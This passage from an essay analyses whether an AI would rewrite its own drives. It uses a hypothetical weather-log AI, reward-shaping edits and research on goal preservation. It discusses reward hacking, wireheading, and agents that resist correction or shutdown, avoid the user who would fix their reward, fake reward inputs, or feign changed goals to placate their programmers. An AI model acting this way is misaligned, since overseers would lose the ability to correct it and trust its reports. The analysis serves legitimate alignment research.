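When the numbers are right, the edit also makes the agent's choices the same however heavily it discounts the future, because the best action in each situation has a reward of 0 and every other action has a lower one. An impatient agent that would otherwise abandon its plan to wait for a larger reward can therefore keep to it by making the edit while it still prefers to wait. But the edit locks in the planner's judgement at the time. If the agent in the example later changed its discount to 0.99, it would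 keep working, even though idling would be better under the original rewards and the new discount.

#### Values from someone else

*MONA* (2025) proposes a training method that resembles Edit A, with an overseer's values in place of the planner's. The method adds the overseer's estimate of how much each action improves the AI's future prospects to the immediate reward, then trains the AI to maximise only that combined immediate reward. *MONA* calls this a kind of reward shaping, the general term for adding rewards to guide a learner.

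The purpose is to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent trained this way has no reason to learn an obscure opening move that earns reward ten steps later, because it gets no credit for the move unless the overseer recognises its value. However, the agent's foresight is only as good as the overseer's. A wrong estimate directly changes a short-sighted agent's behaviour, as the mistaken value of 5 for Middle did.

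### Edit B: paying for the means

Edit B is much easier to make. The AI adds a bonus each time it reaches Middle, and needs to know only that Middle is on the way to the goal. With a bonus of 2, Work gives a reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for Idle. Both agents then work and finish. Any bonus above 1.5 is enough to make the short-sighted agent choose Work.

With a bonus of 4, Work gives a reward of 3, and working and then finishing is worth 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. But the far-sighted agent can also alternate between working and returning forever, collecting 3 points on every second step. That is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so it never finishes. Under the original rewards, this loop is worth −1/(1 − 0.81), or about −5.3, which is far worse than idling.

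For a bonus of size b, the shuttle and the finished task are worth the same when

(b − 1)/0.19 = (b − 1) + 9

which gives a b of about 3.1. Above that, the far-sighted agent stops finishing.

With a bonus of 4, the short-sighted agent finishes, because at Middle it compares 10 with 0. So the edit corrects the reflex but leads the planner to choose a worse plan. The harm arises because the planner counts the bonus as part of the agent's goal. If the AI could apply the bonus only to the reflex, while its planner kept comparing plans by the original rewards, both would favour finishing.

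Another remedy is to use a potential, which takes back the bonus when the agent leaves Middle. Suppose Middle has a potential of 4/0.9, or about 4.44, and Start has a potential of 0. The reward for Work is still 3, but the reward for Return is now −4.44. After discounting, a round trip totals 3 − 4 = −1, as it did originally.

This problem occurred in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen quotes. An agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Sutton and Barto's example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces has the same problem.

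#### How small a bonus can do serious harm

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that in some environments even a slight confusion of means and ends produces the worst possible behaviour. They compare the true reward r with a mistaken one, r̂, which blends in some of the value V, an estimate of how good a situation's long-run prospects are:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

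Multiplying r̂ by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not affect the definition. The number β, above 0 and at most 1, measures how far being in a promising situation is rewarded, under the mistaken reward, as if it were an achievement.

Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states. The common state gives no reward, and the agent usually spends a long time there before it can leave. The instrumental goal gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent may stay there or move on. The terminal goal gives a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state. They score policies by average reward per step, without discounting.

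Suppose M is 20 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. A full circuit takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Let the mistaken reward be 1 at the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1. Under the mistaken reward, a circuit earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. So the agent stays there, and its true average is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

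The theorem extends this to any fixed amount of confusion. However small the minimum β, if M is large enough and the agent leaves the common state rarely enough, every policy that is best by the mistaken reward earns a true average of −1. Two features of the environment make this possible:

- some situations offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often;
- other situations have good prospects and are easy to visit often, but pay well below the average.

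The task with Start and Middle has both features. The agent can receive the reward of 10 for Finish only once, but it can reach Middle every second step, with a penalty of 1 each time. If Finish led back to Start instead of ending the task, the danger would disappear. Finish and Return would then lead to the same place, but only Finish would give a reward, so no bonus for reaching Middle could lead the agent to skip Finish.

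Marklund and colleagues proved the theorem only for their three-situation example and left a general version to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. So the result shows that a small bonus can be disastrous in some environments, but not how common those environments are.

#### Ladders, patients and off switches

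The clearest practical case they cite comes from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to reach a key and complete the level. The learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung instead of going on to the key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can achieve the real goal only once, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely.

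Their other cases are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If its reward function gives credit for each short success, it may never ask for more than a minute, because a cured patient would leave and the credit would stop. In another, the user wants an AI to shut down, and its reward function gives some credit for steps towards shutting down. The AI might then stay on to keep taking those steps.

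Even careful programming can produce rewards of this kind. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An AI that watches her choices can't tell whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. They prove that if people choose single steps by their long-run prospects, but a standard learning method assumes that they choose by immediate reward, with unlimited data the method learns the value function instead of the reward function, up to a constant.

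In the worked example, such a reward would give 10 for arriving at Middle, 8 for arriving at Start and nothing for ending the task. The far-sighted agent would go back and forth forever, because that would earn a total of about 90.5, while finishing at once would earn only 10. Edit A uses the same values safely because it rewards the change in value, so the agent loses what it gained whenever it goes back.

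Evolution seems to have made something like Edit B in people and other animals. Marklund and colleagues cite work on evolved reward functions suggesting that desires for food and play became hardwired because they speed up learning, even though they serve genetic fitness only indirectly.

The weather-log AI would have made Edit B if it came to want copied rainfall figures for their own sake. It can finish the archive only once, but it can copy logs repeatedly. If the bonus for each log were small enough, the AI would finish the archive and enjoy the work more. If the bonus were larger, it might copy the easiest page again and again, or never hand in the last log.

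### Edit C: paying the same for everything

An agent might try to make itself content with whatever it does. Edit C attempts this by replacing all the original rewards with a reward of 10 at every step. For the far-sighted agent, continuing forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, whether it works or idles at Start. Finishing is worth only 10, because it ends the rewards. The agent therefore has no preference between working and idling, but it avoids finishing the task.

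The short-sighted agent doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that the rewards will stop. Every action gives it a reward of 10, so it has no preference among them. If it chose at random, it would eventually complete the task.

Reversing the sign of the constant makes the far-sighted agent do the job as fast as it can, since finishing is the only way to stop the losses. If every step has a reward of −10, carrying on for ever is worth −100, while working and then finishing is worth −10 − 9 = −19. With a constant of 0, the agent would have no preference between finishing and not finishing.

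Both effects appear in experiments on imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's behaviour. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares reward formulas that are always positive with ones that are always negative. With positive rewards, agents tended to survive without completing the task. With negative rewards, they tended to end the episode, and in the simpler environments they learned to complete the task without any examples from an expert, which an observer could easily have mistaken for successful imitation.

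Edit C comes close to wireheading, since the agent gets the same signal of success whether or not it succeeds. The edit is less drastic if the AI makes only the reflex's reward constant and leaves its planner's rewards alone. The reflex then favours no action, so it no longer opposes the planner. Yudkowsky and Soares's AI is in roughly this condition after it deletes its curiosity.

### Edit D: paying for whatever the agent already does

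Edit D gives a reward of 1 to each action the agent's present policy would take and 0 to any other action. The short-sighted agent's policy is to idle at Start and, if it ever got to Middle, to finish. After the edit, Idle and Finish have a reward of 1, and Work and Return have a reward of 0. From Start, idling for ever is now worth 10 even to a far-sighted agent, while working and then finishing is worth 0.9. The short-sighted agent keeps idling, and a planner using the new rewards would also choose to idle. By the original rewards, the agent has still given up a plan worth 8 for one worth 5.

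Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this reward function for a different purpose. They ask whether an AI could work out what people want by watching what they do. To do so, it would have to separate a person's reward function from their planner, which here means whatever turns the rewards into behaviour, including all its biases. They prove that many different pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. For the idler, three of them are:

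- a reward of 1 for each thing it does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward;
- a reward of 0 for everything, with a planner that ignores rewards and idles regardless;
- a reward of −1 for each thing it does, with a planner that always picks the lowest immediate reward.

So the idler might love idling, care about nothing, or hate idling and always do what it hates most. Knowing its complete policy wouldn't tell us which, and neither would preferring simple explanations, because all three pairs are about as simple as an explanation of the policy can be. Any behaviour, even a weak-willed person's, can therefore be described as that of a perfectly motivated agent. This makes steady work without visible reluctance poor evidence that an AI has brought its drives into line with its judgement.

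The simplicity that troubles Armstrong and Mindermann also makes Edit D easy to make. An AI could write the new reward function in a few lines of code if it could call its own policy. It would not need to know the value of any situation, or even what the task was for.

However, the version that gives a reward of 1 can fail to fit the policy it came from. If the far-sighted agent is at Middle after the edit, Finish gives 1 and ends the task, but returning to Start and idling forever is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent therefore returns, whereas the old policy would have finished. The AI can avoid this by giving 0 for what the policy does and −1 for anything else. Knox and colleagues prove that when the best reward in every situation is 0, the action with the highest immediate reward is also best in the long run, so both agents would then follow the old policy everywhere.

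In this corrected form, Edit D closely resembles Edit A. Both give zero reward for a favoured action and a penalty for any other. But Edit A takes the favoured action from the planner, which at Start recommends work, while Edit D takes it from the agent's habits, which at Start are to idle. If the agent already followed the best plan everywhere, the two edits would lead to the same behaviour, but such an agent would have no lapses to correct.

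In the usual picture, the AI decides what is best and then comes to want it. This requires Edit A and at least a rough knowledge of the values. Taken literally, "making its desires match its actions" describes Edit D. If the weather-log AI made Edit D while reading about a shipwreck, and its planner adopted the new rewards, it would have no reason to go back to the rainfall figures.

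## Whether an agent would choose to rewrite its own drives

According to the best-known argument about self-modification, capable agents will protect their goals from change. This gives the weather-log AI a reason to keep its pull towards shipwrecks only if that pull is one of its goals. If the pull merely interferes with its goals, the AI has the same reason to remove it as to protect them.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

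*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; in print 2008) argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would start working against its original goal. The agent can foresee this and judges it by the goal it has now, so it has a reason to resist.

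An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and considers it in some ways more basic than survival. A software agent can make exact copies of itself, so it might accept losing one copy as long as others pursue the same goals.

The choice depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. When it decides, its only goal is still to make paperclips, so it chooses whichever goal would lead to more of them, which is likely to be the old one.

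Bostrom limits the argument to final goals, since intelligent agents routinely change their instrumental goals as they learn. The weather-log AI could therefore develop an interest in rainfall figures as a means of finishing the archive. It would have more reason to hesitate over an edit that might make it want copied figures for their own sake.

### When a drive is an obstacle

Omohundro also expects a self-improving AI to look for its own irrationalities and remove them, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. His simplest example is a circular preference. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving from one city to the next without ever ending up better off by her own standards. He adds that irrationality often comes from conflict between parts of a system that are each rational on their own. This fits the weather-log AI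 quite well, since its attention to unusual material once earned it reward.

In another of Omohundro's examples, developers try to stop an AI from changing itself by making it feel nauseous at the thought of altering its own code. He expects a capable AI to treat the nausea as a problem to solve. It might build a second agent to run the computations it can't bring itself to run, or add a layer of software on top of its code and alter only that layer. The drive would remain but no longer affect the outcome. Similarly, an AI that kept stopping at shipwrecks could leave its drives alone and have a simple program black out the ships' names until it had copied the figures.

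Bostrom is less sure that agents would make themselves consistent. An agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never expects to meet one, becoming consistent may not be worth the effort. Similarly, a distracting drive that took up two per cent of an agent's working time might not justify a risky edit.

The AI would also need to know whether its attraction to novelty was an obstacle or a goal. Omohundro points out that designers may build goals into a system's algorithm without stating them anywhere, and he expects the system to identify those goals before it changes itself. For a trained AI, this could be the hardest step. Its planner might give some weight to novelty while its reflexes give it far more, and nothing in the network would indicate how much of the attraction the AI should keep.

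### Hibbard's proof

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proved a version of Omohundro's claim. At each step, his agent chooses an action and the policy it will use from then on, picking the pair with the highest expected total of discounted utility. Proposition 4 states that such an agent always keeps its current policy. Hibbard concludes that it will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting.

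The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some point switching to a rival policy would be strictly better than keeping the present one. Then the rival must do better after at least one possible observation. But after that observation, the present policy selects the best available pair of action and successor, and the rival's choice is among the available pairs, so the rival can't do better.

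Hibbard makes three assumptions:

- the discount per step is constant;
- the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program;
- the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

Assuming a constant discount excludes the impatient agent that plans to wait for a larger reward and then takes the smaller one, and that agent did have a reason to change its discounting rule. If the environment can't read the agent's program, no one in it treats the agent differently because of what it wants. Requiring a strict improvement means that an agent that saw no difference between keeping its goals and changing them would keep them.

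The proof also concerns an agent that already makes the best choice at every step. The weather-log AI sometimes acts by reflex against its planner's ranking, so Hibbard's result doesn't rule out an edit that would improve it.

### Three ways to judge a changed self

Everitt and colleagues dropped Hibbard's rule about ties and found that the outcome depends on how the agent values its own future. Their model also treats each action as both something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They assume that the agent can make any such change at any time. Real agents can do less, but an agent that declines to use unlimited powers of self-modification would also decline to use weaker ones.

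Everitt and colleagues use the running example of a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. The agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, by typing a certain command instead of a move. To decide whether to type the command, it adds up its expected future utility, discounting later steps. It could make a mistake in choosing which utility function to use for the steps after the change, or in predicting how it will behave during them. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent.

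- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future by its present utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A **realistic** agent scores the future by its present utility function and correctly predicts how the change will alter its behaviour.

An invented example shows how much they differ. Suppose the weather-log AI's utility for a day is the share of that day's logs it copies. It now copies 0.8 of them because it spends a fifth of its time on shipwrecks. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, continuing like this is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. The AI could give itself the utility function that always returns 1, and we assume it would then spend every day from tomorrow reading. Or it could remove the pull towards shipwrecks and copy every log from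 tomorrow. The table shows what each kind of agent would expect from each choice.

| | Change nothing | Always score 1 | Remove the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 0.8 | 9.8 |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 every day after the first edit, for a total of 10. Everitt and colleagues prove that hedonistic agents in general have an incentive to install a utility function that always returns 1, because utility in the model can't exceed 1 and so no plan can score higher. The agent's behavior after that is less certain. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its scores and becomes hard to stop. In milder cases, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down.

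The ignorant agent gives all three options the same value, because it expects to copy 0.8 of the logs whatever it does to itself. It has no wish to change its goals and no reason to avoid changing them, so it may change them by accident. The paper counts it as self-modification when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant agent wouldn't see that damage as a reason to avoid the rock.

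The realistic agent predicts that once every outcome scores 1, it will have no reason to copy anything. It scores that future with its present utility function, which gives 0.8 for today and nothing afterwards, so it leaves the function unchanged. The proof assumes the agent starts with the best policy. The agent then won't hand control to any policy that would act worse after some observation, because doing so has a lower value. Its successor is therefore also a best policy, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The guarantee covers only situations that can arise under the policy the agent follows.

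The column for removing the pull goes beyond the paper, whose theorem assumes an agent that already acts optimally, but it uses the same valuation method. Only the realistic agent sees a gain. It values removal at 0.8 today and 1 a day afterwards, for a total of 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. (A hedonistic agent that foresaw its own changed behaviour would also see the gain, but would still prefer the option worth 10.) So the foresight that leads an agent to protect its goals also lets it see the benefit of editing a drive that obstructs them.

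Everitt and colleagues conclude that a realistic agent "will not self-modify", which is a little stronger than what they prove. Their theorem allows changes that leave the agent's choices equally good by its original utility function, such as a rewrite that makes its program run faster. A realistic agent judges a new utility function only by the behaviour it produces. It could therefore adopt one that values rainfall figures, as long as it still acted equally well by the original.

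#### What a realistic agent might get wrong

The drawback of a realistic agent is that it will resist if its designers specify the wrong utility function and later try to correct it. An AI that counts every copied page, including inaccurate ones, would see the institute's correction as a threat to its page count.

Everitt and colleagues mention another difficulty, exploration, which applies directly to the weather-log AI. An agent needs to try unfamiliar things to find out whether its beliefs about the world are wrong, so designers often make it act at random now and then. The agent usually estimates that these experiments lower expected utility. A realistic agent may therefore rewrite itself to stop exploring. If the AI's attraction to novelty began as a way to make it explore, its planner would count only the hours lost and delete the attraction. The AI would then lose its best chance of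 discovering that one observer had recorded inches where the others recorded millimetres.

The theorem also has a gap, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that the agent won't change its utility function, but the agent might still change the perceptions that the function takes as input. The chess agent could keep its goal and reprogram the chessboard to report wins that never happened. (Everitt and several co-authors returned to this kind of tampering in papers published between 2019 and 2021.) Hibbard suggests computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of its observations. For example, he can't see or hear his dogs, but he judges that they are content because his model has them asleep in the kitchen. Such an agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate, since false ones would make it worse at getting what it wants. Hibbard supports the idea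 with two small worked examples but has no general proof, and it requires the designer's description of the goal to match something in the agent's learned model.

### Learners that aim at reward

A well-known argument against goal preservation comes from reinforcement learning. Suppose a learner tries to maximise the total reward it will receive, and predicts that someone will replace its reward function next week. To predict its total correctly, it should use the old function for this week and the new one from then on. If the new function gives more reward, the replacement increases the total. Since the learner is maximising only that total, it has no reason to protect the function that produces it, and the best replacement is one that always gives the maximum reward. A penalty for changing its own code wouldn't help, because the replacement would remove the penalty too.

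This argument describes the hedonistic agent and is correct about it, while Omohundro's is correct about the realistic agent. Omohundro allows for both. If a chess robot's utility function is the size of its internal count of games won, it can increase the count without playing chess, but if its utility function concerns games won in the world, it gains nothing by doing so. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes the same distinction in a note, which says that its claims about advanced AI do not cover learners whose only goal is to maximise reward, because they may wirehead.

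Miller and colleagues, in an earlier draft of their paper, deny that such a learner changes its goal. If an AI built to pursue some goal X ends up manipulating the internal gauge that measures X, they think people were mistaken about what it wanted. In their view, it always wanted a high reading and pursued X only until it found a better way to get one. This preserves the principle that agents judge changes by their present goals, but makes it less useful for prediction, because an observer who has only seen the AI pursue X can't tell whether it wants X or a high reading.

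Training by reward does not settle how a system would value a changed self either, since the system may pursue whatever earned reward without representing the reward itself as something to maximise. Such a system could be hedonistic or realistic, or could have no consistent way of valuing a changed self. If the weather-log AI is hedonistic, the usual picture no longer holds, because it would value an edit that made it enjoy transcription no more than one that made it enjoy everything.

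### An agent with random desires

The arguments so far concern particular kinds of agent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what to expect from an agent when we know nothing about what it wants. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. A separate random number represents how much she wants each way the world could turn out, and no outcome is favoured in advance.

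Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or she can change her desires, after which she will certainly choose a. If she keeps them, she will get either a or b with her old desires, whichever outcome she likes better. If she changes them, she will get a with her new desires. If the values she assigns to these three outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the one she values most, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

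This gives goal preservation some support without assuming anything about what the agent wants. Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible of the means that Bostrom thinks suit almost any goal, which also include survival and acquiring resources. But the support is modest. Gallow expects the same bias in many other decisions but can't say how many, because he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. He also assumes that desires are drawn at random only for the sake of argument, since an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do it.

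Exceptions are also easy to invent. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and at first her only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes her goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button changes it back. She could therefore keep her original goal only by never pressing the left button.

Gallow's result has little bearing on edits that don't alter later choices. If Sia cares only about which prize she gets, and would have chosen *a* anyway, she is indifferent between keeping her desires and changing them. The weather-log AI would be in a similar position if its edit only made it like the work its planner had already chosen.

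### Motives that other people can see

In a 1987 article, the economist Robert Frank argued that a purely self-interested person who could choose his own utility function might want one with a conscience. Many ventures earn the most when both partners are honest, even though either could cheat without being caught. If a conscience produces signs that are hard to fake, such as a blush, then even unreliable signs can help honest people find one another and share gains that cheats miss. If anyone could fake the signs effortlessly, the conscience would bring no such advantage.

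Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, gives a more violent case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), developing an idea of the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, and he responds to threats with encouragement, so the robber can no longer gain anything by threatening him. Making himself irrational was rational by the standards the man had before he took the drug and will have again when it wears off.

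Omohundro and Bostrom both recognise exceptions like these. Omohundro's example, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is an agent that adds to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and shows the new function to a potential attacker. Bostrom's is an agent that makes honouring its commitments a final goal, and lets others verify this, so that they will trade with it. Both also mention an agent that saves storage by deleting a part of its utility function that it expects will never affect a decision.

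Miller and colleagues tell a story about changes of this kind. An AI that cares only about paperclips reaches roughly human intelligence, and its programmers become afraid of it. They would like to keep it for the fame and fortune it will bring, so they ask what it can do to reassure them. The AI considers promising to look after their interests, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and that they probably know this. It changes its utility function instead, giving equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects this to produce more paperclips than being switched off would. Later it gives a third of the weight to the flourishing of humanity, rewrites its code so that people can read its goals more easily, and gives itself a strong aversion to yielding to blackmail. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips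 by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI can sometimes serve its current goal best by changing it, because other agents respond to the goal itself. They imagine a villain with a scanner that can read utility functions, who threatens to destroy everything the AI values unless it adopts a different one. This is their reply to the objection that an AI could keep its old goal and still adopt any behaviour that leads to more paperclips, since the villain would detect the old goal however the AI behaved.

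Their draft describes a simpler game, shown here with numbers added for illustration. Alice can be nice to the AI, which gives it a utility of 10, or mean, which gives it 0. The AI promises to reward her if she is nice, which would reduce its utility by 3. But once she has been nice, the AI gets 10 if it breaks the promise and 7 if it keeps it. Alice expects it to break the promise, so she is mean. Now suppose the AI visibly gives itself a penalty of 5 for breaking promises. Breaking this one would leave it with 5, so it will keep the promise, and Alice is nice. The AI ends up with 7 instead of 0, by both its old and new utility functions.

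An AI that deals with Alice repeatedly might keep its word to protect its reputation, without editing its goals. Miller and colleagues accept this but note that a reputation is less reassuring when the AI can edit its goals, since it may later want different things than it did when it earned that reputation.

According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually want to change its utility function only if it cares how others treat it, others can at least partly observe what it wants, and it expects the change to advance the goals it already has. An AI far more powerful than anyone else would have little reason to make such a change. An AI among many fierce competitors might give up almost all of its original goals. This argument depends heavily on others being able to verify the change, because an AI that could convincingly fake a new utility function would serve its original goals better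 by faking the change than by making it.

The weather-log AI works alone, so it has no one to impress with its motives. It would have a strategic reason to edit its drives if the institute inspected candidates before assigning the job and chose the one that most wanted to copy rainfall figures.

### Adopting a motive for its benefits alone

Alice rewards the AI's motive because she expects the AI to act on it. In 1983, the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in which the reward for a motive does not depend on acting on it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you in the morning, and you keep the money even if you never drink the toxin.

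By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking the toxin will bring you nothing except illness. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink, even though most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would be useful, since intentions depend on reasons for the action itself. He ruled out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention.

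A self-editing AI could act as its own hypnotist and give itself a desire to drink the toxin strong enough to last until the afternoon. It would then drink the toxin. If it planned at midnight to delete the desire after being paid, it would not intend to drink, and a billionaire who could read its plans would not pay. So an AI can adopt a motive solely for the benefits of having it, provided it also accepts what the motive will make it do. By its old goals this would be a worthwhile trade, because it values a million dollars more than avoiding a day of illness.

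Gallow describes an agent that would benefit from controlling its later choices even though its goals never change. The agent, Sia, wants only paperclips. A predictor that is never wrong has studied her program, and it gave her 100 paperclips if it predicted that she would hand one back at the end. She will learn the prediction before that final choice unless she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it.

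In Gallow's version, Sia picks the act she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. If she doesn't know the prediction, she hands back a paperclip, because learning that she does so is evidence that she received 100. Once she knows the prediction, handing one back is only a loss, so she refuses, and the predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she can't bind her later self, she therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, hands one back, and ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. If she can bind herself to hand one back whatever she learns, she ends up with 99. To do this she has to keep to a plan even when she later reasons that she should drop it, but she doesn't need any new desires.

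The weather-log AI's problem is easier than Kavka's because the benefit of wanting to transcribe comes from transcribing, so the AI's reason for having the motive is also a reason to act on it. But the motive could outlast the reason. Bostrom compares some changes of goal to having a child. People may decide to become parents without much liking children, and correctly predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake. An AI that came to value copied rainfall figures in the same way would still want to copy them after the institute had cancelled the archive.

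### Which edits an agent's present goals allow

A realistic agent judges an edit by predicting what it will do afterwards and scoring the result by its current goals. It will readily accept an edit that makes a reflex follow the planner, provided it has correctly identified the reflex's pull as an obstacle. It will accept an edit to the planner's own rewards only if the new rewards lead to plans that are at least as good by the old rewards. Rewarding progress can meet this condition, but rewarding everything equally doesn't. The agent can also accept a change to its final goal, but usually only when someone else can see the change and will respond to it. Only a hedonistic agent would choose to give itself the maximum score for everything.

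The theory supports the claim that an AI would have reason to rewrite its drives, but only within limits that the usual picture leaves out. It doesn't imply that the AI would make itself want whatever it is doing. Even an edit within those limits depends on the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what its self-modifications will do.

A mistaken prediction would be hard to undo if the edit reached the planner. Suppose the AI made copied logs a final goal and valued them so highly that it never finished the archive. It would judge any correction by the new goal and have a reason to resist changes to that goal. Making the edit temporary wouldn't necessarily help. In the story by Miller and colleagues, the AI suspects that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism to restore its old utility function, and it uses considerable computing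 power to look for it. An edit confined to the reflex is safer, because the planner keeps its original goals and can reverse the edit if it goes wrong.

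## Where the comparison with reward tampering holds and fails

The argument's last premise is that an AI rewriting its drives is doing the same kind of thing as an AI tampering with its reward. Both may change the same lines of code, but what the AI wants from the change can differ, and that affects whether it goes on to copy the weather logs.

### Two ways to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended. A reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer, computes the observed reward from whatever information reaches it. An agent can therefore improperly raise its observed reward by changing the function or falsifying the information.

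In reward function tampering, an agent changes the reward function itself. For example, a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always gives the maximum. In input tampering, the reward function stays the same but its input is false. A hypothetical self-driving car that is rewarded for arriving discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

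Suppose the weather-log AI's reward function reads a progress report. The AI could tamper with the function by making it return the score for a finished archive regardless of what the report contains. Or it could tamper with the input by altering the report to list 200,000 copied logs.

Whether a change counts as tampering also depends on what the designers assumed. They expect the reward function to match their intentions only under certain conditions, for example that the agent doesn't rewrite the function or dodge the people who correct it. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the function as influencing it in a way that breaks one of these conditions. If the AI raised its own interest in rainfall figures, that would be tampering if the institute had assumed the setting would stay fixed, even if the AI then copied every log perfectly, but not if the institute had told the AI to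 adjust it.

So the perfectly motivated AI can be a tamperer by definition, simply because it lacked permission. Its incentives are a separate matter.

### Planning with the current reward function

In Everitt and colleagues' running example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds. One setting determines the reward for each rock in the goal area, and another the reward for each diamond. Each setting can be +1 or −1. Both start out wrong, so the agent gets +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. Stepping onto the user's square corrects both settings, while stepping onto a square that holds a setting flips it.

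Suppose the agent can reach two rocks and one diamond. An agent that maximises the reward it will observe flips the diamond setting to +1, keeps away from the user and pushes everything into the goal area. It then gets a reward of 3 at every step, but the result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 under the reward function its designers intended.

That agent adds up

R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

where S is the situation at each step and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function at that step. It scores each future moment by the settings that will be in force then, like the hedonistic agent in the 2016 paper on self-modification. The remedy is to use the current settings throughout:

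R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Under the current settings of the agent in the grid, two rocks in the goal area are worth 2. If the agent flipped the diamond setting, it would later push the diamond in as well, and that future is worth 2 − 1 = 1 under its current settings, so it has no reason to inflate its reward.

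However, this agent also avoids the user. After a correction it would collect only the diamond, which its current settings value at −1. Avoiding the user breaks one of the designers' conditions, so the agent is still tampering, but now to keep its reward function unchanged. To remove this incentive too, designers can make the agent plan as though it will keep using its current settings, whatever happens to them. It then expects 2 from the rocks on any route, so it has no reason to avoid the user. When it meets the user, its settings change and it collects the diamond.

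An AI can change the numbers in its reward function and still keep the function, in the sense Everitt and colleagues use, as long as any policy that is best by the new function is also best by the old one. Edit A, which rewards progress, meets this condition, but Edit C, which gives the same reward for everything, doesn't. This gives a formal test for the weather-log AI. A rewrite that passes preserves its old goal, even if the institute would object to the AI having made it.

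The result assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate, as the AI that dealt with Alice did.

#### Why false inputs remain tempting

Planning with the current reward function doesn't remove the incentive to falsify its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its own view. If it adds four and goes to the goal area, a reward function that counts the diamonds in view gives it 4. The agent can predict this outcome and score it with its current, unaltered function. The result is still 4, so the plan scores highly despite the safeguard.

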